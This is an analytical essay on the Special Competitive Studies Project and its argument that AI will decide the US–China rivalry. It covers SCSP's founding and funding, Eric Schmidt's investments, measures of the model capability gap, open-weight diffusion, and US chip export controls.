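# The Special Competitive Studies Project and the US–China AI race

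## What SCSP is and why it says AI will decide the contest with China

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a privately funded American think tank that works on technology and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021 and chairs it. Ylli Bajraktari is its chief executive. SCSP holds that the outcome of the rivalry between the United States and China will depend on AI and a group of related technologies, and that much of it will be settled between 2025 and 2030.

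SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up to advise it and the president. Schmidt chaired the commission and Bajraktari was its executive director. When its mandate ended in October 2021, they continued the work at SCSP with private money and a wider brief. In the preface to SCSP's first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), they wrote that "getting AI right was only the beginning", and the report also covered biotechnology, energy, computer chips and communication networks. Many of the commission's staff joined them. SCSP's *Who We Are* page lists a chief operating officer, a chief of staff and a legal director who held senior posts at the commission, as well as former CIA officers and congressional aides.

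SCSP modelled itself on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 with Henry Kissinger in charge. Kissinger gathered people from industry, universities and government to write a national agenda for the contest with the Soviet Union, and 65 years later he lent his name to Schmidt's venture. Bajraktari has said that Schmidt and Kissinger liked the older project for its "focus on a competitor", according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. In 2024 SCSP modelled its *Vision for Competitiveness*, the sequel to the 2022 report, on NSC-68, the 1950 government paper that argued for a large military build-up against Moscow.

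Schmidt funds SCSP. Its launch press release, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), describes the group as a subsidiary of a Schmidt foundation. It also names a bipartisan board of four: Robert Work, Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, who had all held senior national security posts, and Mac Thornberry, who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. SCSP writes for people with similar backgrounds. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, described drones buzzing over technology executives and uniformed Army officers at SCSP's exhibition in Washington. In March 2026 SCSP set up a commission on quantum technology, co-chaired by Bajraktari and two sitting senators, one from each party.

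Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Race framing means describing AI development mainly as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. SCSP openly uses this framing. In 2022, Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote, "There will be winners and losers".

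### The argument in five premises

SCSP published *Mid-Decade Challenges* in September 2022, after 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts. Its case comes down to this:

1. Competition between the United States and China is the defining feature of world politics.
2. Leadership in emerging technologies is the centre of that competition.
3. The leader gains wealth, military strength and influence over other states' political systems.
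4. The years 2025 to 2030 are the critical window.
5. The United States must therefore organise to win.

The US and China are rivals, but people who accept this can disagree about whether the rivalry defines world politics. NDU Press' *Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade*, from the US National Defense University, calls China the most serious great-power challenger but also, for now, the least threatening one. Schmidt's own language is milder than his think tank's. SCSP wrote in 2024 of an "existential competition" with China and its partners. In October 2026 Schmidt told a San Francisco audience that the AI rivalry is not zero-sum and that China is not an enemy, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with a strong incentive to select those remarks, but they match what he reportedly told a former Chinese deputy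 foreign minister in 2019.

Many in Washington agree that technology is at the centre of the contest with China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called it "the central front" in an April 2026 essay, which chipbriefing excerpted in its *Weekly*. But this is an interpretation of events, as SCSP partly concedes in its 2022 report. Without a competitor like China, the report says, many of the same technologies could look like areas for collaboration or mere commerce, so the rivalry is at least part of what makes them strategic. AI has also become more important to SCSP's argument. In 2022 SCSP treated it as one battleground among several, special because it powered the others. In his later cover letter to SCSP's *Seizing the Tech Future*, a set of memos for the incoming Trump administration, Bajraktari presented winning the AI competition as the way for America to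 secure its position as a global leader.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl rejects the idea of "a single finish line and a single victor" and argues that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. Both pieces concern the race in general, and Kahl explicitly criticizes the Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025. The objection applies only partly to SCSP, which has always tracked many technologies and scored them separately. It applies more strongly to SCSP's later memos, whose argument depends mostly on AI.

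SCSP is forecasting when it describes what the leader in AI will gain and when those gains will become permanent. Its claim that the United States *must* organise to win combines a value judgment with a practical claim. The value judgment is that free societies and an American-led order are worth defending. Many readers will share it, but data on chips or patents can't prove it. The practical claim is that competing harder makes the bad outcome less likely instead of driving China to compete harder too. SCSP does allow for this danger, and has called for a new relationship with Beijing to reduce the risk of escalation.

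*A Competitiveness Agenda*, the chapter that sets out SCSP's programme, divides the work of organising into six tasks. The United States would create a hub, inside government or partly outside it, to spot important technologies early, write an action plan for each and fund it with public and private money. An industrial strategy would bring back the manufacture of critical parts and attract skilled workers from abroad. Existing agencies would regulate AI sector by sector and concentrate on its most consequential uses. The other three tasks concern foreign policy, the armed forces and intelligence. SCSP was still promoting the programme in *Comments of the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2026), a filing on federal research rules. It noted that the federally funded share of national research and development (R&D) fell by nearly a third between 2010 and 2019, and repeated its call to raise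 federal R&D spending to one percent of GDP by 2030.

### What losing would look like

The 2022 report persuades largely through its vivid description of an American defeat. China first gains control of the world's digital infrastructure, including networks, payment systems, and platforms for search and social media. Countries whose power grids and ports run on Chinese equipment will not risk crossing Beijing in a crisis. American allies align themselves with China, vote with it in international bodies and accommodate its demand for data, while other governments copy its surveillance methods. China uses its strength in robotics and cheap mass manufacturing to build weapons that outmatch American ones, and annexes Taiwan. It then cuts off the supply of leading-edge chips, 92 percent of which came from Taiwan according to a 2021 industry study that SCSP cites. The American military is crippled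 and the United States falls into a depression.

SCSP calls this "plausible" and puts no probability on it. The whole chain is much less likely than any one link, though SCSP partly answers this by saying that even part of the chain would leave a darker world. SCSP also says that dependence on Chinese technology already gives Beijing influence, and that countries reliant on it have changed their votes and their positions on Taiwan. This is the right sort of evidence to look for, but it is hard to interpret because governments already friendly to Beijing are also the most likely to buy Chinese equipment.

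The United States and China can each hurt the other by cutting off supplies, although the 2022 picture shows only one country with that power. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) recounts how the two countries rapidly escalated trade and technology restrictions on each other over 2025, then negotiated to roll them back.

An attack on Taiwan is the worst event in SCSP's picture of America losing, but it is also the part that least fits the claim that AI will decide the contest. China could attack while trailing in AI. SCSP's own reasoning about the window even gives China a motive to attack if it thinks it is losing, because leaders who expect decline may gamble before it arrives.

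### Why 2025 to 2030, and how the window looks now

SCSP chose these years partly because it expects China to decline. In 2022 it predicted that an ageing population and a slowing economy would close Beijing's window of opportunity around the end of the decade, "unless technology provides an escape ramp". It said Chinese leaders knew this and so might take more risks before 2030, and that their military was building the capability for a full-scale invasion of Taiwan. SCSP repeated the point in 2024, adding that China's population had peaked, its property sector was in crisis, and the slowdown had delayed China's hope of becoming the world's largest economy, "possibly in perpetuity".

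SCSP also argued that AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and new forms of energy were maturing together, and that the companies and countries that built the dominant platforms would control systems everyone else relied on. Meanwhile, the European Union and China were writing rules that American firms might have to follow. Finally, SCSP pointed to the political calendar, since a presidential term would begin in 2025, with one full congressional cycle before it. The calendar was a good reason to publish a report in 2022, but it isn't evidence that 2025 would be a historical turning point.

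The arguments about Chinese decline and early platforms also imply different policies. If Chinese power is about to fade, the United States can be patient and mainly has to avoid a war during a dangerous few years, but patience would be a mistake if early platforms lock in.

Nearly two years into the period, little looks settled. In 2022 SCSP gave the United States modest leads in biotechnology and quantum computing and warned that it could lose both. The June and September 2026 assessments on SCSP's *Publications* page still put the United States ahead in both, with China still catching up. In small modular reactors, a compact type of nuclear plant, SCSP finds America ahead in innovation and China ahead in building and deploying. Chinese self-driving cars had covered over 149 million miles by mid-2025, against 106 million for American ones. The contest is tightening, and China's strength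 lies in making and using things at scale. But losing ground need not be permanent, as SCSP's history of 5G mobile networks illustrates. It wrote that Chinese-backed firms were on their way to controlling network hardware across large parts of the world until American diplomacy and restrictions on chip sales slowed them.

The prediction about risk has a mixed record so far. The escalation of 2025 fits it, but the truce that followed does not. Just Security reports that by the end of that year, Washington was declining to answer Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls (rules that restrict sales of technology abroad) for fear of upsetting the truce. Beijing has not invaded Taiwan. The forecast runs to 2030, so none of this refutes it.

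SCSP still calls the years to 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future". Yet its 2022 report also describes "a multi-decade competition", and Featherston (2026), in *Tech Edge*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the technology contest a "long game" that no single breakthrough will win. The evidence fits this longer view better. The years to 2030 are important, but they would be decisive only if one side gained an advantage that the other could not later overcome. AGI might be such an advantage. SCSP did not include it among its reasons for the window in 2022, but by 2024 it was warning that other nations would strive to build AGI first. If AGI arrives before 2030, and if whoever has it first can keep the lead, SCSP's claim about the window would hold.

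### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt has money in the AI industry and urges the government to treat AI as important. In October 2022, Eamon Javers reported for CNBC that Schmidt had helped write AI laws in Washington without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. He had filed a disclosure with the commission. According to EPIC, a privacy group, it ran to 38 pages, far longer than the other commissioners' filings, and the government withheld all of it from a public-records request. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, summarising another outlet's reporting, said that at least 57 AI companies had taken money from his venture funds or from funds in which he holds a stake.

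In July 2023, Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* extended the charge to Schmidt's role in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that put more than $50 billion into the American semiconductor industry. His family foundation held shares in several chip companies, including Nvidia. While the bill was before Congress, he called it "vital" in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* that did not mention his financial interest.

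In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project also reported on Schmidt's Chinese holdings. In 2019, while he chaired NSCAI, a Schmidt foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI investments. Because SCSP operates as a programme of that foundation, the group suggested that Chinese AI companies may indirectly be funding SCSP. It inferred this from the funding structure, and no one has traced such a payment.

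A spokesperson for Schmidt told the group in 2023 that he "has fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and had volunteered his time under administrations of both parties. The spokesperson was addressing legal compliance, but critics mostly object that the public could not see what Schmidt owned while he was advising on how to spend its money. SCSP declined to comment on the 2024 findings.

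None of this shows that SCSP is wrong. Whether Taiwan made 92 percent of leading-edge chips doesn't depend on who owns shares in Nvidia. The interests also conflict, since an investor in Chinese AI firms stands to lose from the harder line that SCSP recommends. An author's interests matter when readers have to trust the author's judgment, and when the author would profit from the recommendation. SCSP's proposal to combine public and private money to back chosen technologies therefore deserves more scrutiny than its account of the rivalry. So do its comparisons of the two countries' progress, which SCSP described in 2022 as "initial assessments" drawn from data, trends and expert opinion.

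## How SCSP judges China's AI progress

SCSP's comparisons depend on how it defines being ahead. A country can lead by having the best model, the most compute, the best researchers or the most electricity for data centres. It can also lead by using AI more widely at home, or by persuading other countries to use its AI.

The United States leads on some of these and may be losing on others. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, the commission that advises Congress on relations with China, says American models are better, partly because of the US advantage in compute. But Chinese models are cheap and have permissive licences, and the paper warns that American companies could lose "the race to a global user base".

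A lead on one measure can even help the rival on another. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that America's chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Suppose a company in Texas runs a Chinese model on American chips rented from an American cloud provider and becomes more productive. China gains a user, and the productivity gain appears in American statistics. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raises this problem. More and more American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, so some of America's apparent success at spreading AI is also a success for Chinese developers.

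Talent and energy are better indicators of who will lead in a few years than of who leads now. In January 2025 SCSP still called the United States a top destination for the best AI researchers. It worried more about electricity, since data centres could consume as much as 8 percent of the American supply by 2030 and slow permitting could hold back new power plants. Patterson, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, is less sure about talent and thinks it is premature to assume that America will keep leading AI development.

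### The ratings of 2022 and 2025

In 2022 SCSP compared the two countries in twelve technologies. It judged that the United States had a small lead in AI and that China was catching up quickly. SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), also called the Gaps Analysis, repeated the exercise for the incoming Trump administration. For each technology, SCSP judged who was ahead and which way things were moving, and rated its confidence in each judgment. For example, it had high confidence that China led in advanced batteries, but low confidence that the trend was contested.

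SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the report's entry on AI, rates both position and direction as "contested", with moderate confidence. Yet in the report's key findings, SCSP says that the United States "maintains leadership" in AI. The two statements are compatible if the key findings refer only to inventing AI and the entry also counts selling and using it. SCSP does say in the key findings that China excels at commercialisation in several sectors, but it doesn't use this to explain the difference.

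SCSP's method leaves a lot to judgment. SCSP looks for both numbers and qualitative evidence about technology in use, and treats trends in scientific publications only as indirect evidence. It chooses different indicators for each field, which is sensible because no single measure would suit both batteries and AI. But its note on method gives no formula for turning the evidence into a rating, so a reader can't work out what would have moved AI from "contested" to an American lead. SCSP also uses the term "confidence intervals", which in statistics means ranges of numbers, for words that express how sure its analysts felt.

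China's progress in AI is harder to judge than its battery manufacturing because AI has no equivalent of the gigawatt-hour, so SCSP had to rely on less direct evidence. In 2023, China had the capacity to make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries, against 93 in the United States. Even this comparison needs care, since Chinese factories produced less than 40 percent of their maximum cell output that year.

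One measure is private investment, which in 2023 was almost nine times as high in American AI as in Chinese AI. This shows how much American companies had to spend, but a Chinese lab that trains a good model cheaply will look weak by this measure. The figure also leaves out government money, even though SCSP's key findings name China's "centralized funding" as one reason the gap was narrowing.

American AI patents and publications were starting to decline, which SCSP linked to big technology companies becoming more secretive about their research. If secrecy is the reason, the decline is a poor measure of the research's quality. SCSP also noted that China had the most developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. This might reflect lively competition, or many companies making similar products.

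The entry's best evidence about the models themselves was DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese start-up. SCSP cited a report that V3 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and a recent version of Meta's Llama. But OpenAI had by then published work on models that reason at length before they answer, and SCSP mentioned such reasoning as a step towards AGI. V3 had caught up with a good American model, but not with the best. SCSP seems to have been unsure how far China had caught up. It described Chinese models as competing with "second-tier" American ones, then said that China's open models were "on par" with closed American ones.

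SCSP also noted that Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, was among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Downloads are a measure of developers' interest, not of how many went on to build something useful, and they exclude copies shared elsewhere. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track.

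"Contested" was a fair summary of such mixed evidence, and moderate confidence was about as much as it could bear.

### How wide the gap was in late 2026

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) compares the best American and Chinese models on a better measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) into one score. The best American model led by roughly 26 points in September 2023. The lead fell to about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and rose to about 9 in November. A later comparison puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 158.

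SCSP was right in 2022 that China was catching up quickly. Its 2025 rating of the direction as contested also holds up, because the gap has both widened and narrowed since then. SCSP now says its chart shows "rapid convergence", which fits the period up to January 2025 much better than the months after it. USCC wrote that the gap "narrowed dramatically in 2025", but SCSP's chart shows a wider gap that November than in January. Both could be right if they relied on different tests, or if USCC counted from just before R1, since the starting point makes a large difference.

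Other researchers measure the gap by how long ago the leading models could do what the followers can do now. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites one such estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, published another in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Sebastian Raschka calculated his own in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Schmidt also has a figure, which China Daily put in the headline of its report on his October talk.

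| Source, 2026 | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Leading open-weight models and the best closed ones, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Open-weight models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| SCSP, October | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, on Epoch's general index | 5 points |
| Schmidt, as reported in October | Chinese and American AI | 6 months |
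| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, on general benchmarks | About 3 months |

The 5-point gap SCSP found between Kimi K3 and the American frontier is closer to the other estimates than it looks. By SCSP's figures, the frontier rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 no later than October 2026, or at least one point a month. At that pace, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, or a little less.

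The remaining differences come partly from the tests. Skill at breaking into computer systems does not necessarily improve at the same rate as general benchmark scores. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which may make a model look better on a general index than on an unfamiliar task. Raschka assessed a newer Kimi model than SCSP did, and compared it only with publicly available closed models. If an American company had a stronger unreleased model, the real gap would be longer.

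Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, and can be used to compare countries only because the best open models are Chinese. Raschka estimated that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind.

The United States therefore still had the best models in late 2026, by three to seven months. That lead hardly matters to a company choosing a model to answer customers' emails, but it could matter a great deal to one defending its network against attacks that only the newest models can carry out.

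The release of Kimi K3 also revived an argument about how Chinese companies keep up. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Much of the debate concerns distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way from American models. SCSP also accuses Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation, but it acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark scores can't separate the two.

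Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* goes further, arguing that distillation alone can hardly explain such a narrow gap, given the talent and money going into Chinese AI. This is plausible, but the gap itself is weak evidence for it, because a company that relied heavily on distillation would trail the leaders by a few months, and so might a very good company with fewer chips. If American companies managed to block distillation, only the first company would fall far behind.

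### From the best model to the most popular one

In October 2026 SCSP also published a staff memo, *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use. According to *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default* (2026), a sponsored NewsUSA article that promotes the memo, SCSP's staff argue that technological leadership matters only if governments, companies and developers choose American AI by default.

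The memo's main precedent is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. America led in wireless research, but Huawei connected much of the globe because it offered lower prices, better financing and faster construction. SCSP's staff think China is repeating this with capable, cheap AI models that anyone can download, and they write that developers have shifted measurably towards these models. In their view, the advantage comes from adoption, and openness is useful because it leads to adoption.

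They want the United States to respond by strengthening its own open models. Developers would get easier access to compute, capital and shared infrastructure. Buyers would get new tools for checking whether a model works for their purpose, and people who had used AI successfully would share how they did it. Regulators would judge a model by what it can do and how people use it, instead of treating public weights as a danger in themselves.

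Other evidence supports the worry about adoption. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers want. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to China's cheaper open-weight models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers as choosing models based on what they can afford, what they can get access to and how much control they have. A slightly higher benchmark score gives them little reason to choose an expensive American model.

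The comparison with Huawei is weaker once a country has adopted the technology. The House committee recalls that replacing Chinese telecommunications equipment took years and cost American taxpayers billions of dollars. A developer can't switch off a model that someone has downloaded, and replacing it mostly means changing software. This can still be tedious for a company that has customised the model and built products around it, and the committee warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. But Beijing would have much less leverage over a country that runs downloaded models than over one that depends on Chinese engineers to keep its phones working. Countries that use Chinese AI through a Chinese company's servers would be in a weaker position than those that download it.

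In the memo, SCSP changes its view of what the race is for. In January 2025 it called China's open models a "wildcard" and was mainly interested in whether they would help China get round restrictions on hardware. By October 2026 it saw their spread as the main contest. This was partly a return to its original view, since its 2022 description of an American defeat was largely about countries that ran on Chinese networks and platforms.

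If the new goal is adoption, private investment is weak evidence of who is winning. SCSP would need to know who uses which models, for what, and how easily they could switch. Schmidt seems pessimistic. According to a China Daily headline, he said most countries may end up using Chinese models.

### Whether there is one race

Kyle Chan, an AI expert at the Brookings Institution, has said that "China is running a different kind of race", according to *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026), a post by a student fellow at Georgetown. Chan thinks the United States is pursuing breakthroughs on the way to AGI while China concentrates on diffusion, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding defines as the widespread adoption of new technologies. Chan was commenting on the race in general, not on SCSP.

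There is a good economic argument for caring about diffusion. A country gets little from a brilliant model that few people use, and might gain more from a slightly worse one used in every factory and hospital. Wide use matters more than a lead at the frontier if a model from six months ago is good enough for most work, but less if the newest models can do important things that older ones can't do at all.

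A country can aim for diffusion without achieving it. CSIS cites a McKinsey survey in which Greater China and North America were level in commercial use of AI. CSIS adds that the available measures are based on conflicting definitions of diffusion. For example, good digital infrastructure may give many Americans access to AI without ensuring that they do much with it.

SCSP accepts much of the objection. It has long distinguished between inventing a technology and deploying it, and it has now used the phrase "diffusion race" in a title. Its robotics commission, which issued preliminary findings in October 2026, starts from the idea, stated on SCSP's home page, that America must turn its lead in AI into an ability to build and use robots at scale.

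But SCSP still describes diffusion as a contest that one country wins. That makes some sense for adoption abroad, where a ministry that picks a Chinese model for its public services may not pay for an American one as well. It makes much less sense for adoption at home, where both countries could do very well. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to read scans takes nothing away from an American one. China's gains would hurt the United States only indirectly, for instance by making China richer and better able to pay for weapons.

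### How much Beijing directs

SCSP's 2025 key findings contrast America's strong private sector with China's centralised funding. The House Homeland Security Committee takes a similar view, calling China's release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world more dependent on China. SCSP's own evidence on AI is more mixed. Its 2025 entry credits most of China's progress to universities and a few national champions such as Alibaba and Baidu, but it also describes many developers and several start-ups around Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2026 SCSP distinguished between companies by their connections to the state, finding documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models but only indirect ties for MiniMax and for Moonshot, which made Kimi K3.

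Chinese companies have their own reasons to give models away. A company that is short of chips can't easily serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, and publishing the weights lets other people supply the compute. It also wins attention from developers who would otherwise use a better-known American product. Brookings sees both Beijing's priorities and such constraints as factors, though the state can support a business strategy without having designed it.

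The House committee says that Chinese developers have begun to make money from their open models, and treats this as the next phase of the state's plan. But start-ups giving away an expensive product would eventually need to charge for it even without such a plan. A case where profit conflicted with the plan would be stronger evidence. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed because that was more profitable, even though fewer foreigners would then use them, it would be hard to argue that Beijing was directing them to spread Chinese AI as widely as possible.

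## SCSP's case for export controls and alliances

Chinese AI companies are short of chips partly because the United States has, since October 2022, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. SCSP welcomed those controls and asked for more.

Supporters of export controls argue that they make the American lead in AI last longer. Only a few companies can make the best AI chips or the equipment to produce them, and nearly all are in the United States or friendly countries. If their governments stop them from selling to China, Chinese developers have less compute, so they train fewer strong models or train them later. Some supporters add that a longer lead would allow more time to make AI safer.

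The claim about suppliers has the best evidence. For example, the study that SCSP cites puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips at 92 percent. But the United States doesn't control all the suppliers, so export controls also depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments restricting sales of chipmaking machines, and on China remaining unable to build its own.

It is harder to show that export controls have left Chinese developers with less compute. Someone would have to add up the chips they buy legally, smuggle, rent abroad and make at home, then compare the total with what they would have had without the controls. To show that having less compute keeps them from building good models, one would also need evidence that chips hold Chinese labs back more than talent, data or electricity does.

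The size of the American lead also doesn't show whether export controls have worked. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models trail by three to seven months. Chinese labs might have caught up by now if they could have bought every chip they wanted, or the controls might have made little difference.

### What SCSP has asked for

In a September 2022 speech at an SCSP summit, Jake Sullivan announced that the United States would seek "as large of a lead as possible" over China in strategic technologies. It had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The export controls followed in October.

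SCSP set out its own position late that year in *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage*, the report of its economy panel. It argued that controls aimed at particular military buyers don't work well in China, because Beijing deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries and a blacklisted company can set up a subsidiary under another name. SCSP therefore wanted to keep sensitive technology from all Chinese companies and all companies ultimately controlled by Chinese owners, wherever they are based.

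SCSP also wanted wider use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American restrictions to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. After the US government used the rule against Huawei in 2020, Huawei's phone business and share of the telecommunications market shrank. SCSP suggested using it against ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, and against whole sectors such as quantum computing.

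SCSP wanted limits on investment as well as exports. American firms took part in 58 investment deals in China's chip industry between 2017 and 2020, and SCSP worried more about the expertise they brought than about the money. It proposed barring American investors from funding and advising Chinese start-ups whose technology would fall under export controls if it were in the United States. It also wanted stricter screening of Chinese investment in America.

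SCSP admitted that American leverage "may be fleeting". In 2018 Chinese experts identified 35 technologies for which China depended heavily on foreign suppliers, but China was working to reduce that number. SCSP concluded that the United States should act quickly. One could also conclude that the United States should save its leverage for an emergency, since every use gives China another reason to end its dependence. SCSP faces this dilemma itself, because its report also recommends threatening to cut off key technologies to deter a Chinese attack, a threat that is weaker if China has already lost access to them.

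### The data-centre report with Strider

In May 2025 SCSP and Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, presented *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a study of Chinese data centres. Strider searched public sources for facilities that Chinese organisations owned and had announced before March 2025. It looked for the Chinese terms for "intelligence computing center" and "supercomputing center", and for official descriptions of machine-learning work. It found 207 facilities, of which it counted 106 as operational and 101 as only announced.

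Strider counted more than 750 exaflops of computing capacity in China (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). China's official target for AI computing in 2025 was 105. But over half of the 750 belonged to centres that were not yet operating. Strider also counted a partly built centre as operational, at its full planned capacity, so even the remaining 350 or so overstates what China could use.

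The comparison with the target is also uncertain because Strider usually couldn't tell which level of precision a data centre's reported figure referred to. Computers can do more calculations per second if each is less precise, and AI work often uses lower precision. By the report's conversion, a target of 105 at the higher precision equals about 210 at the lower one. If all the data centres reported figures at the lower precision, the "operational" total was about 1.7 times the target instead of more than three times.

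Strider and SCSP explain these problems and write that the figures "reflect long-term potential, not present-day output". Strider nevertheless announced in its press release that China's "actual processing capacity far exceeds official targets". The study supports the more modest conclusion that China was planning a very large expansion and had built a good part of it.

It also contains some evidence that the controls were limiting China's access to AI chips. In policy documents, Chinese authorities told data centres to combine AI chips with ordinary processors and supercomputers, which Strider and SCSP took as a sign that AI chips were scarce. That inference is reasonable, but a government with plenty of AI chips might also want to use spare capacity.

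Strider then looked for military connections among 856 organisations that owned, ran or supplied the centres, or were direct parents of companies that did. It found that 88 of them, about one in ten, had ties to the Chinese military, to the defence industry or to entities under American restrictions. Its definition of ties was broad enough to include registered military suppliers whatever they sold. The finding is weak evidence for the report's description of the whole expansion as a "state-driven, globally networked campaign", but it better supports a narrower recommendation that the Commerce Department look again at companies with direct military ties that are missing from its lists.

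The other recommendations were to work with allies to track Chinese data-centre projects abroad, and to control software. In 2023, a data centre in Chengdu that advertised its Chinese hardware used 49 foreign software applications and 11 Chinese ones. SCSP and Strider wanted allied governments to restrict updates and technical support for such foreign software in military-linked facilities. This could work for specialised commercial programs, but it would do little about open-source tools, which anyone can download.

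*China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a report by the armed forces communications association AFCEA, says Bajraktari called the competition zero-sum when the study came out. "Whoever ends up being the first will set the rules of the road," he said. In October 2026, Schmidt told his San Francisco audience that the competition was not zero-sum. If every Chinese gain is an American loss, the United States should use export controls to try to slow all Chinese AI, including AI that reads medical scans. Otherwise, it has reason to aim the controls more narrowly at military uses.

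### American policy in late 2026

Washington loosened its controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. The January change concerned Nvidia's H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Washington had previously let Nvidia sell to China. Officials used to refuse applications to export such chips by default, but they now consider them case by case, as JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains.

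The rule caps exports to China at half of American sales. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumed that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American customers, which would limit exports to China to 850,000. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* reached a similar figure of about 890,000, including a comparable AMD chip. It concluded that sales on this scale would seriously boost Chinese frontier AI and let Chinese labs serve far more users.

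In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

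Beijing was partly responsible for this. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes how the government let a few important AI developers buy the chips while it limited imports and pushed for self-sufficiency. This complicates the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, because Beijing had noticed the danger of that dependence.

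The US government was meanwhile concerned about Chinese companies that use chips without importing them. In May 2026 it issued guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad. Exporters already need a licence to sell advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company is. Chinese developers could still rent computing power from foreign data centres, and in November the government acted against that too.

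The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will provide a significant volume of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

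The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the government never enforced it and had announced its withdrawal in May 2025.

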